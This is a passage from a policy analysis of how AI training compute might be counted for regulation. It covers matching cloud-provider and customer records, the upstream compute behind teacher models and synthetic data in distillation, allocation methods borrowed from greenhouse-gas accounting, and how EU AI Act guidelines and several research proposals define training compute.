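| Customer A: rented | 4.32 million | 6.22 × 10^24 |
| Customer B: rented | 2.88 million | 4.15 × 10^24 |

The provider's total is above a threshold of 10^25 operations, although the provider has trained no model. Neither customer is above it. But if customer A rents the same amount from a second provider and uses both rentals to train one model, that model takes 1.24 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Neither provider can tell this from its own records, so somebody has to add up customer A's entries across providers.

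This would only work if providers reported in the same format. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting. Each of the large cloud companies gives customers its own tools to track usage. CSET suggested that standard usage reports would make it easier for customers to track their use across several providers. A regulator could use the same reports. CSET also proposed that standards bodies such as ISO work with companies that already track compute internally.

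Some mismatches would remain even with perfect reporting formats. Reported rentals would exceed reported sales when a customer rents from a foreign provider that does not report, and fall short of them when a provider sells to a foreign customer that does not report. A regulator could also exempt small customers and have each provider report its sales to them on one combined line, so that the totals still match. Any mismatch left after these adjustments deserves attention, because unclaimed compute may be a training run that a customer failed to declare. Electricity accounts, by contrast, spread unclaimed power over other users through the residual mix.

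### Two estimates of the same training run

How closely the two sides' figures can match depends on the method each uses. Erben and colleagues call the two usual ways of estimating training compute the hardware-based and parameter-based approaches. The parameter-based approach uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

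Providers have most of the inputs for the hardware-based estimate, and developers have the inputs for both. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They can differ even when neither party has made a mistake. Suppose customer A trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives 4.8 × 10^24 operations, but the hardware record shows 6.22 × 10^24, 1.3 times as many. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. Eight would give 6.4 × 10^24, close to the hardware figure.

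Many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a compute estimate that assumes the wrong number format can be off by a factor of two. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so an estimate based on all of them would be far too high. Utilisation is also hard to determine from outside because it varies between and within runs.

A tolerance of 1.4 would therefore be too tight for an automatic accusation, because if 1.4 is the average gap, many pairs of estimates made honestly will differ by more. A tolerance of 2 would prevent most false accusations, but customer A could then report 3.1 × 10^24 operations, half its true figure, and still pass.

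The regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by matching chip-hours before it matches operations. Both parties have the invoice, so a tolerance of 1% or 2% might be enough for chip-hours. Suppose customer A declares 5 × 10^24 operations and leaves out some of its rental to support that figure. The discrepancy in operations is a factor of 1.24, which is well within the normal gap between the two methods. But A has also declared only 3.47 million chip-hours against the provider's 4.32 million, and the missing 850,000 far exceed the tolerance.

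The wider tolerance would then apply only to the conversion from chip-hours to operations. Customer A could still claim a utilisation of 32% instead of 40%, and the regulator would have to ask for training logs or compare the claim with the parameter-based estimate. Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two approaches as one way to verify a declared figure. This comparison would be most useful for models near a threshold. If the threshold is 10^25, a single estimate between about 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves doubt about whether the model exceeds it.

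### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows which account rented the chips, who paid, what type they were, how many ran, for how long, and in which data centre. It can often tell from the power draw whether the chips were busy. According to Erben and colleagues, one advantage of training compute is that third parties such as compute providers can potentially verify usage without access to proprietary information.

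The provider usually does not know what the chips were doing. Thousands of closely connected chips working at a steady rate for weeks suggest a training run, but large simulations can look similar, and a customer may train a model and serve users on the same cluster. The provider also cannot tell from billing data which model a job belonged to. Customer A's 6.22 × 10^24 operations may have gone into one model or five. The provider's record therefore gives only an upper limit on the operations any one of A's models could have used there, and A has to report how they were divided among its models. The law's inclusion rules then determine which operations count as training, and whether those include failed runs or experiments.

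Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to detect undeclared runs. Both would work better if providers knew who their customers were, since a developer can open accounts through subsidiaries or brokers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. The department had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on training runs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to ask customers for their identity and business purpose before selling them enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

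American providers must comply with sanctions and export controls, which give them strong reasons to check who is buying. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer headquartered in China will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These controls do not require the provider to report how many chip-hours an ordinary customer used, so the reconciliation would need a separate reporting duty.

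## How much compute lies upstream in teacher models and synthetic data

The records of a developer and its cloud providers cover the operations they ran to train the developer's own student model. They leave out the operations that others had already used for the teacher models it learns from. These can far outnumber the operations in the student's own training, so a ledger's upstream total depends mostly on how much of the teachers' compute it includes.

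### Three amounts of compute behind one student

Epoch AI distinguishes three sources of compute in distillation: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's generation of the outputs that the student learns from. (Laws differ in which of these they count.) The rule of six covers both training runs, while generation needs only the two operations that produce a prediction:

- Training: 6 × parameters × tokens in the training data

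- Generation: 2 × parameters × tokens generated

Both apply to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, only the parameters in use count.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Another developer adds 4 trillion tokens of human-written text and trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on the combined 5 trillion.

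| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training | 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Generation of synthetic text | 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion | 8 × 10^23 |
| Student's training | 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion | 9 × 10^23 |

Including the teacher's training raises the student's compute count nearly 60-fold, from 1.7 × 10^24 to about 9.8 × 10^25.

The middle figure assumes the developer keeps everything the teacher generates. If the developer discards three of every four tokens as wrong or repetitive, producing 1 trillion usable tokens takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations, more than three times as many as training the student. A ledger should therefore count all the tokens the teacher generated, including those the developer discarded.

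In distillation on probabilities, the teacher writes no new text, but it has to process every token the student learns from in this way to supply its probabilities for the next token. If this were done for all 5 trillion tokens, it would take 4 × 10^24 operations.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, give a formula for the total cost of this second kind of distillation. With the rule of two for each prediction, it becomes:

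total = (6 × student's parameters × student's tokens) + a × (2 × teacher's parameters × student's tokens) + b × (6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's tokens)

The factors a and b determine whether the total includes the teacher's predictions and the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues set each of them to 0 or 1, which gives four scenarios. The last column applies these to the running example, with the 1 trillion generated tokens in the middle term:

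| a | b | Situation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The teacher has so many uses that its cost to one student is negligible | 9 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 0 | The teacher already exists, or its developer wants it for other purposes too | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 0 | 1 | The developer has to train a teacher, but stores its outputs and reuses them | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher and runs it for a single student | 9.8 × 10^25 |

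Busbridge and colleagues count slightly more than two operations per parameter because their models are small and read long texts. In such models, comparing each token with earlier ones adds noticeably to the compute. This correction shrinks as models grow, so it would matter little for a teacher with 400 billion parameters unless the texts were very long.

Teachers also do more than write text or supply probabilities. Epoch AI points to reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to the Chinese model Kimi K2, whose developer used other models to generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and improve their data. The same formulas apply here. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens to decide which to keep performs 1.4 × 10^24 operations, more than the student's training in the example.

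### How Scope 3 would divide the teacher

The factors a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, but the four scenarios use only 0 and 1. Emissions accountants often use values in between, because a factory usually has many customers and each is responsible for part of its emissions. GHG Protocol calls dividing a facility's emissions among its products allocation. It advises companies to avoid allocation where they can, for instance by metering each production line separately. If they can't, they should divide the emissions in proportion to a physical quantity, such as mass, volume or number of items, that reflects what causes the emissions. If no physical quantity does, they can divide the emissions in proportion to the products' market value. The shares must add up to 100% of the facility's emissions.

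Levi Strauss, the jeans company, used several of these quantities in one inventory. It divided the emissions of fabric mills by mass, those of garment factories by number of items, and those of shops by floor space.

The teacher's operator can count the tokens the teacher generates for each customer, so the compute used for generation can be assigned directly. The compute used to train the teacher has to be allocated, because a single training run benefits every later user and each user's part cannot be measured separately.

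Tokens are the obvious physical quantity for allocating the teacher's training compute. Suppose the teacher generates 10^15 tokens over its lifetime, a figure assumed for illustration. Generating them would take 8 × 10^26 operations, about eight times the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues note that running a language model typically takes significantly more compute than pre-training it, so a ratio above one is plausible. The student used 10^12 of these tokens, or 0.1%, so its share of the teacher's training is 9.6 × 10^22 operations, about a tenth of the student's own training.

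Other ways of dividing the teacher give very different results:

| Basis for the student's share | Share | Teacher's training charged | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens over the teacher's lifetime | 0.1% | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Revenue over the teacher's lifetime | 0.2% | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Tokens generated up to the date of the report | 5% | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
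| Only tokens used to train other models | 10% | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| No division | 100% | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^25 |

The second row assumes that the teacher's total revenue is $5 billion and that the student's developer pays $10 million for the teacher's tokens, at twice the average price. GHG Protocol warns against allocating emissions by market value when customers pay different prices for the same product or when prices change often, and both are common for AI services.

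The third row reflects the practical difficulty that the student's developer has to report while the teacher is still in use, before anyone knows the teacher's lifetime output. If the teacher has generated only 2 × 10^13 tokens by then, the student's share is 5%, and it falls every month as other customers use the teacher. The regulator would have to accept a forecast or keep revising the figure.

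The fourth row divides all of the teacher's training compute among the models trained on its output, even though only 1% of its lifetime output is used that way, and assigns none to people who use the teacher to write emails. A regulator interested only in training compute might prefer this method, but the GHG Protocol's rules give it little support, because the emails are also a product that customers pay for.

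The teacher compute counted toward the student grows a hundredfold from the first row to the fourth, even though everyone has reported honestly. Under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the student would trigger duties in the fourth row but not in the first three.

### Teachers as capital goods

Machines, buildings and vehicles are capital goods, which a company uses for years to make other things. Financial accountants spread their cost over those years, but the GHG Protocol requires companies to count all the emissions from making a capital good in the year they acquire it.

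A teacher is like a machine in that a company makes it once and then uses it for a long time. If the student's developer downloads the teacher's weights (the values of its parameters) and runs the model itself, the developer has arguably acquired a capital good and would count all 9.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer instead buys the same trillion tokens from the teacher's owner, it has bought a service and would count 9.6 × 10^22. The teacher compute counted would therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, even if the two students learned from identical text.

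The mismatch between yearly accounts and single models also affects how teacher models are counted. If a developer downloads the teacher in December and trains the student in January, the teacher appears in the first year's account but not the second's, even though the threshold applies to the student.

Counting a machine in full works partly because each machine goes to one buyer at a time, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights. If two developers download the teacher and each train a student, their upstream entries for the teacher's training add up to 1.92 × 10^26, twice the compute that training took. Dividing the teacher's training compute among all users by tokens avoids this, because the shares add up to the true total. But the student's total is then only 1.8 × 10^24, barely above the 1.7 × 10^24 its developer would report if it ignored the teacher's training. No single number can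 therefore give a regulator both a correct total for the whole industry and a warning that a small student learned from a very large teacher.

### What a student gains from its teacher

One argument for counting all of the teacher's compute is that its training made the student better. Early cases suggest that this improvement is large. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only the compute used to train DistilBERT would have made it look far weaker than it was.

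Microsoft used GPT-4o, a stronger model, to produce much of the training text for phi-4, released in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that generating this synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage of training. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. In the running example, generation takes almost 90% as much compute as training the student, because the teacher has 13 times as many parameters as the student.

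More recently, Busbridge and colleagues measured how a better teacher affects its student, training teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the student's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Two teachers that predict text equally well are therefore equally useful, even if one took twice as much compute to train. The extra compute would add to the student's upstream total without improving its abilities.

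They also compared distillation with ordinary training. When they counted the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary training always produced a better student than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation did better only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only while the student's compute stayed below a limit that rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training matched distillation.

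These results support arguments both for and against counting the teacher's compute in full. Under a cap that ignores teachers, a developer can gain from distillation, up to that limit. Counting the teacher in full removes the gain, which is a good reason to count it. However, a student with a lineage of 9.8 × 10^25 operations will be considerably weaker than a model trained directly with that many. For students above about 10 billion parameters and budgets above 10^25 operations, the best split under the fitted formula is about equal between the student's training, the teacher's predictions and the teacher's training, although this is far beyond the scale of the experiments. In the running example, the teacher's training takes 98%. Nobody would train such a teacher for one student, and attributing all of its training to one student overstates what that student received.

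A bigger teacher may not even help. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then used each to train the same student, with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, on a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token. The rule of six gives 5.1 × 10^20 operations for the student's own training. Six of the teachers compare as follows, with their compute calculated by the same rule:

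| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's tokens | Teacher's training compute | Multiple of student's training | Gain in student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 30 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 5.1 × 10^20 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 8 billion | 30 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.8 | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^21 | 6 | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 6.8 × 10^21 | 13 | 3.5% |
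| 8 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 × 10^22 | 28 | 2.8% |

The gain from a teacher is its student's average improvement across 15 benchmarks over a student trained without one. Training the largest teacher on ten times as much text reduced the gain from 4.3% to 2.8%. Even a teacher with a quarter of the student's compute produced a small gain.

The differences are small. The student averaged 40.1% without a teacher, so a relative gain of 4.3% is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also found the benchmark results noisier than their other measures. On unseen text from the same source as the training data, the teacher with the most compute improved the student's predictions by 4.0%, close to the best result of 4.3%. The evidence that gains level off is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reverse. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar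 cap on a teacher's effective strength when the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it.

Larger teachers also helped in studies of other kinds of model, with diminishing returns in at least one case. *TESSERA v2* (2026) tested Earth observation teachers with 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. The student's overall score rose from 0.563 to 0.584 and then to 0.593, so the second doubling added less than half as much as the first. The paper's reason for training a large model before distilling it is that "the teacher absorbs the pretraining compute". In recommendation systems, *Rec-Distill* (2026) found that the student gained 73% of the teacher's improvement from more parameters, 61% of its improvement from longer input sequences and 64% of its improvement from more data.

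A figure like 73% is a share of an improvement in quality, not the student's share of the teacher's compute. A teacher may need many times more compute for a small improvement. None of these studies provides a way to convert between the teacher's operations and the student's abilities.

The amount of output probably matters too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains from the teacher and how much compute is available to train it. The lower count of 1.7 × 10^24 already includes both. The brief covers adversarial distillation, in which somebody copies a model's abilities without permission, and identifies step-by-step reasoning as a prime target. A trillion tokens of worked solutions may teach a student much more than a trillion tokens of small talk,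 although dividing by tokens would treat them alike.

Distillation is also common in large commercial models. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models, released in 2025, from a larger one called Behemoth. One of them, Maverick, was codistilled, meaning that teacher and student trained at the same time. Some of the teacher's operations then come too late to affect the student. A ledger would need a cut-off for such cases, such as the last teacher output on which the student trained.

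### Data about somebody else's model

The student's developer needs to know how much compute went into the teacher, whether it reports all of that compute or only a share, but the teacher's developer may keep the figure secret. Companies have the same problem with their suppliers' emissions. The best solution is to get the supplier's figures for the particular product. A common substitute is to multiply the money spent by average emissions per dollar.

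Spending would be a poor guide to upstream compute. If the student model's developer negotiated its bill for using the teacher down from $10 million to $5 million, its estimate of upstream compute would halve, even though the teacher had used the same amount of compute. If the developer downloaded the teacher's weights for free, the estimate would be zero.

An estimate from the teacher's size is better but can still be very rough. Suppose the student's developer knows only that the teacher has between 200 and 600 billion parameters and was trained on between 20 and 60 trillion tokens. The teacher's training then took between 2.4 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 operations, a ninefold range.

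To make such differences in data visible, GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) would require companies to break down their Scope 3 emissions by type of data. These are working drafts from March that had not yet gone to public consultation. One option would separate figures into those based on measurements or specific data, those based on spending, and everything else. Another would separate primary data, secondary data and spending-based estimates. The first would also let a company put emissions it cannot or will not break down in an "unclassified" group, and the second might too. The requirement received 80% support in a working-group vote.

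A compute ledger could label its upstream entries in a similar way. In the running example, the developer would label the 8 × 10^23 operations for generation as calculated from the supplier's token count, and the 9.6 × 10^25 for the teacher's training as calculated from published specifications, if any exist. GHG Protocol cautions that the type of data alone does not show how accurate a figure is. A supplier's own number can be wrong, and the supplier may have an interest in understating it.

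Another draft would let a customer take a share of a supplier's total emissions only if the supplier is homogeneous, meaning that its emissions are fairly uniform across its operations. A large AI company that trains chat, video and robotics models would be unlikely to qualify. Dividing its total compute among its customers could attribute compute to a student model for video models it learned nothing from, so the student's developer should ask for figures on the specific teacher model.

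The drafts would also make companies report at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. Companies would have to estimate all of these emissions, at least roughly, to show that they had left out no more than 5%. Both requirements received 87% support, although the working group considered the objection that a company might as well report any emissions it has already estimated.

The duty to estimate everything would be useful for compute, because a developer could no longer leave out a teacher on the ground that its size is secret. The 5% allowance would work less well. With the teacher counted in full, the student's upstream total is 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and 5% of that is 4.8 × 10^24. The developer could omit both the generation of the synthetic text and a second teacher trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. Together these would take more than five times as much compute as the student's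 own training. A regulator could avoid this by setting the allowance as a percentage of the legal threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, a 1% allowance would be 10^23 operations, which is smaller than either item, so the developer would have to count both.

### Teachers trained in-house

A developer that trains its own teacher model has all the data it needs to count the training compute, but under the emissions rules it would not count that compute as upstream. The GHG Protocol excludes sources a company owns or controls from the emissions of its purchases, since those sources belong in Scope 1 or Scope 2. By analogy, training a teacher on the company's own cluster is direct compute for the company, but the same operations are upstream for the student model because they went into the teacher it learned from.

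The following table shows both views of the running example. It counts the teacher's training in full and assumes the developer uses its own cluster for everything it runs.

| Source of the teacher's outputs | Company's ledger | Student model's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the teacher and ran it | Direct 9.8 × 10^25, upstream 0 | Direct 9 × 10^23, upstream 9.7 × 10^25 |
| The developer downloaded the teacher and ran it | Direct 1.7 × 10^24, upstream 9.6 × 10^25 | Direct 9 × 10^23, upstream 9.7 × 10^25 |
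| The developer bought the outputs from the teacher's owner | Direct 9 × 10^23, upstream 9.7 × 10^25 | Direct 9 × 10^23, upstream 9.7 × 10^25 |

Who trained and ran the teacher affects the company's entries but not the student's, which depend on what the operations were for. If the developer had rented the machines for its own runs, those operations would count as rented rather than direct compute in both ledgers.

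Reporting by calendar year can also hide the compute behind an in-house teacher. Suppose a company trains the teacher in 2025, then generates the text and trains the student in 2026. Its 2026 account shows 1.7 × 10^24 operations of direct compute and no upstream compute. This is correct, since the company reported the other 9.6 × 10^25 operations in 2025. The rule for capital goods does not add the teacher's compute to the 2026 account either, because the company made the teacher rather than acquiring it. But a regulator looking at that account could not tell that the student was trained on text from a model with more than 100 times its training compute. The regulator would need a separate record for each model, listing the models and synthetic datasets used to make it and the compute behind each.

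## What current rules and proposals count as training compute

Existing rules for training compute all count the operations that adjust a model's parameters in its final training run. They differ on whether to count abandoned runs, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of teacher models and reused models. In the running example, training the student takes 9 × 10^23 operations, generating its synthetic text takes 8 × 10^23, and training the teacher took 9.6 × 10^25. Depending on the rule, the student's developer would report from 9 × 10^23 to 9.8 × 10^25 operations.

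### The industry standard

The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief on measuring training compute sets narrow rules for what to count. It recommends that developers exclude model versions and branches they discard, because no information from them goes explicitly into the final model. It also excludes recomputation done to save memory, because this does not make the model more capable. If recomputation raised the student's training from six operations per parameter per token to eight, the chips would perform 1.2 × 10^24 operations, but the developer would still report 9 × 10^23.

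The brief counts several component models as one only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part. If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains the combination, all of their compute counts toward one total. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together count as two models with separate totals, even if customers always use them as a pair.

Developers usually train a teacher and its student separately, so the student's total is 9 × 10^23. The brief does not mention distillation or synthetic data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this kind of gap a distillation loophole, because a developer can train a model on a teacher's outputs without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that its developer made partly by distilling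 the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute for training R1.

The exclusion of discarded branches is also open to dispute. Suppose the developer trains three versions of the student in full and keeps the best. The chips perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations, but the developer reports only a third of them, even though choosing among three versions probably improved the model. Erben and colleagues still support the exclusion, comparing failed experiments to insights from earlier research, which also improve a model but are not counted in its total.

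Epoch AI's estimates for individual models are similarly narrow and omit synthetic data generation. This is probably unavoidable for a database that covers many companies, because few developers publish how much text they generated.

### Synthetic data and teachers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, counts the compute used in all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", but does not mention teacher models used in distillation.

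The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, the companies that place models on the EU market, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. To determine whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters and compares the total with an indicative threshold of 10^23. The student, at 9 × 10^23, exceeds it. To determine whether the model poses systemic risk, the provider counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

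Synthetic data that is not publicly accessible belongs in the cumulative total, along with any outputs the developer threw away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, on the ground that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The student's total therefore depends on how selective its developer is and on whether it publishes the text:

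| Synthetic text | Cumulative compute of the student |
|---|---|
| Private, developer keeps everything | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Private, developer keeps one token in ten | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Private, developer keeps one token in twelve | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Publicly accessible | 9 × 10^23 |

A developer that kept one token in twelve would be just above the threshold for systemic risk. If it had published the text, it would be at less than a tenth of the threshold. Publishing also gives the text to competitors, which will deter many developers but not those that already planned to release their data. The Commission's reason is convincing for a company that collects text from the web and cannot tell who or what wrote it, but much less so for the company that generated the text and has the logs.

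The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train a parent model, or teacher, for distillation. In the running example this matters more than any choice about synthetic data, because the teacher's training alone is almost ten times the threshold. The European Commission gives no reason for the exclusion, which fits poorly with the general rule because training a teacher solely to produce a student contributes to the student's capabilities in much the same way as generating synthetic data does. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might read Recital 111 more broadly.

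Other exclusions cover training reward models and similar helper models, recomputation, safety evaluations, and experiments that help only through what people learn from them. The exclusion for experiments includes failed attempts to generate synthetic data, so it can conflict with the rule that counts discarded samples. Suppose a developer generates ten datasets with ten different sets of instructions and trains on the best. The compute used to generate the other nine could be counted as discarded data or excluded as failed experiments.

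Readers have disagreed about what the EU requires for distillation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, advises that the operations used to create the original model must be taken into account for a distilled version. The list of exclusions contradicts this for cumulative compute. Casper and colleagues credited the European Commission's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), with counting teacher models. The draft counted synthetic data generation and the training behind reused weights, but its rules on cumulative compute did not mention distillation.

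DLA Piper's conclusion may still hold for some companies that distil their own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If the student legally counts as a later stage of the teacher, the teacher's classification covers it regardless of the student's own compute total. A student with a separate pre-training run on 5 trillion tokens looks more like a new model, but the Commission's guidelines do not settle whether it is one.

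### Reused weights and later modification in the EU

A developer that reuses a model's weights has to include the compute that produced them. Some developers make a small model by deleting parts of a large one and then training what remains. If the student's developer made it this way from the teacher and kept the rest of the training the same, the student's cumulative compute would appear to be 9.8 × 10^25. With distillation, it is 1.7 × 10^24. The total depends heavily on whether the developer reuses the teacher's weights or trains the student on its outputs, although either method can transfer much of what the teacher learned.

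A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the teacher, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. That limit is about ten times lower than the one based on the teacher's actual compute, so a company modifying the teacher has a good reason to ask for the original figure.

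The European Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute. Technology's Legal Edge objects that fine-tuning has changed some models' capabilities considerably with far less. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its own modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model has high-impact capabilities too.

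Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the test applies only to outside modifiers. Under the draft, an original developer could also have created a distinct model by modifying its own. The final guidelines treat all its later work as part of the same model, so the developer must keep adding the compute to the same total.

These counting rules still seem to apply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, repeats the threshold of 10^23 and reports no change in what counts. It dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and to 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is probably a typo for 18 July 2025, when the Commission issued them, but a provider near a threshold should check for a reissued text.

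### Counting what depends on the model's current state

In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues would count less synthetic data than the Commission does. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The study applies the second question to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took only about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. The games also depended on how well the program played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program. For these reasons, the study counts the compute used to generate them.

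Ordinary synthetic text fails both tests. A developer can store it, sell it or use it to train several models, much as it can with human-written text. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend not counting the compute used to generate it, though they acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting it. Under their rule, the student's total is 9 × 10^23.

If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead, the study would count the teacher's predictions but not the teacher's training, provided the teacher does not change while the student trains. Supplying probabilities for all 5 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^24 operations, which would bring the student's total to 4.9 × 10^24. The study lists such distillation among the processes that depend on the model, but this seems hard to reconcile with its own test, because the probabilities that a fixed teacher assigns to a fixed text do not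 depend on the student. A developer could store them and train any number of students on them, as long as the students divided text into the same tokens. A strict application of the two questions might therefore exclude them.

When two models improve each other during training, the study counts the training of both. This would probably cover some codistillation, such as Meta's joint training of Maverick and Behemoth, but only if the teacher also learns from the student. If only the student learns from the other model, it learns from a teacher that is still changing, but the teacher's training does not depend on the student.

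To spare developers from tracking small items in detail, Erben and colleagues let computations go untracked if together they make up less than 20% of total training compute. The student's developer could use this allowance if the teacher supplied probabilities for only 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^23 operations, about 15% of the combined total. They chose 20% because estimates of training compute are uncertain by about that much, and because thresholds distinguish between models that differ by a factor of ten. The allowance can still determine whether a model near a threshold is reported as above it. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could leave almost a fifth untracked and report slightly less than 10^25. A regulator could ask for the missing items, but it would first have to suspect that they mattered.

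The study also counts less compute than the Commission does when models are combined. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, in a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the component networks process each token. The Commission's rule on reused weights gives a total of 10^26 operations. The study by default counts only the largest component, which gives 10^25. It argues that combining models mostly exploits abilities they already have, but concedes that a developer could hide compute this way and that regulators might then have to add up the components.

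### Counting everything a developer spends or buys

Casper and colleagues, by contrast, want a developer to count all the compute it spends upstream of the finished system, including data curation, discarded branches, recomputation and training teacher models. They would count even multiplications by zero if the chips performed them. Their reason is that every exclusion gives developers an incentive to move work into the excluded category.

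They make two main exceptions. The first is for activities that only reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exception, a developer near a threshold might cut safety work to stay under it. The developer would have to justify each exemption, because many activities make a model both safer and more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because of this overlap.

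The second exception is for open resources that the developer obtains for free. Casper and colleagues argue that records of how these models and datasets were made are often inconsistent, and that everyone can already use them, so the resources set a minimum level of capability that takes no effort to reach. Without a safeguard, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the earlier compute. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might still count a resource that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

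The student's total then depends on where the teacher came from. The following figures assume that the developer runs the teacher itself, keeps all the text and has no failed runs or recomputation to add:

| Teacher | Teacher's training counts? | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
| Private model, trained in-house | Yes | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| Another company's free, open model | No | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Developer's own open model, released three months before the project | Yes, if the regulator adopts the exception | 9.8 × 10^25 |
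| Developer's own open model, released a year before the project | No | 1.7 × 10^24 |

A developer could move from the third row to the fourth by waiting six months. That is a long delay in this industry, so few would wait just to change how their compute is counted, but a company that releases models regularly might find that last year's open model is exempt even though it hadn't planned for this.

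Outputs from somebody else's closed model are harder to classify. Casper and colleagues count compute that a developer incurs through purchases, and suggest estimating unknown amounts from context and the market price of compute. Suppose the developer paid $10 million for its trillion tokens, a chip costs $2 an hour, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The money would have bought 5 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is nine times the compute used to generate the text. Part of the difference may be profit, and part may be the seller recovering the cost of training the teacher. The price-based estimate would then include an arbitrary share of the teacher's training compute.

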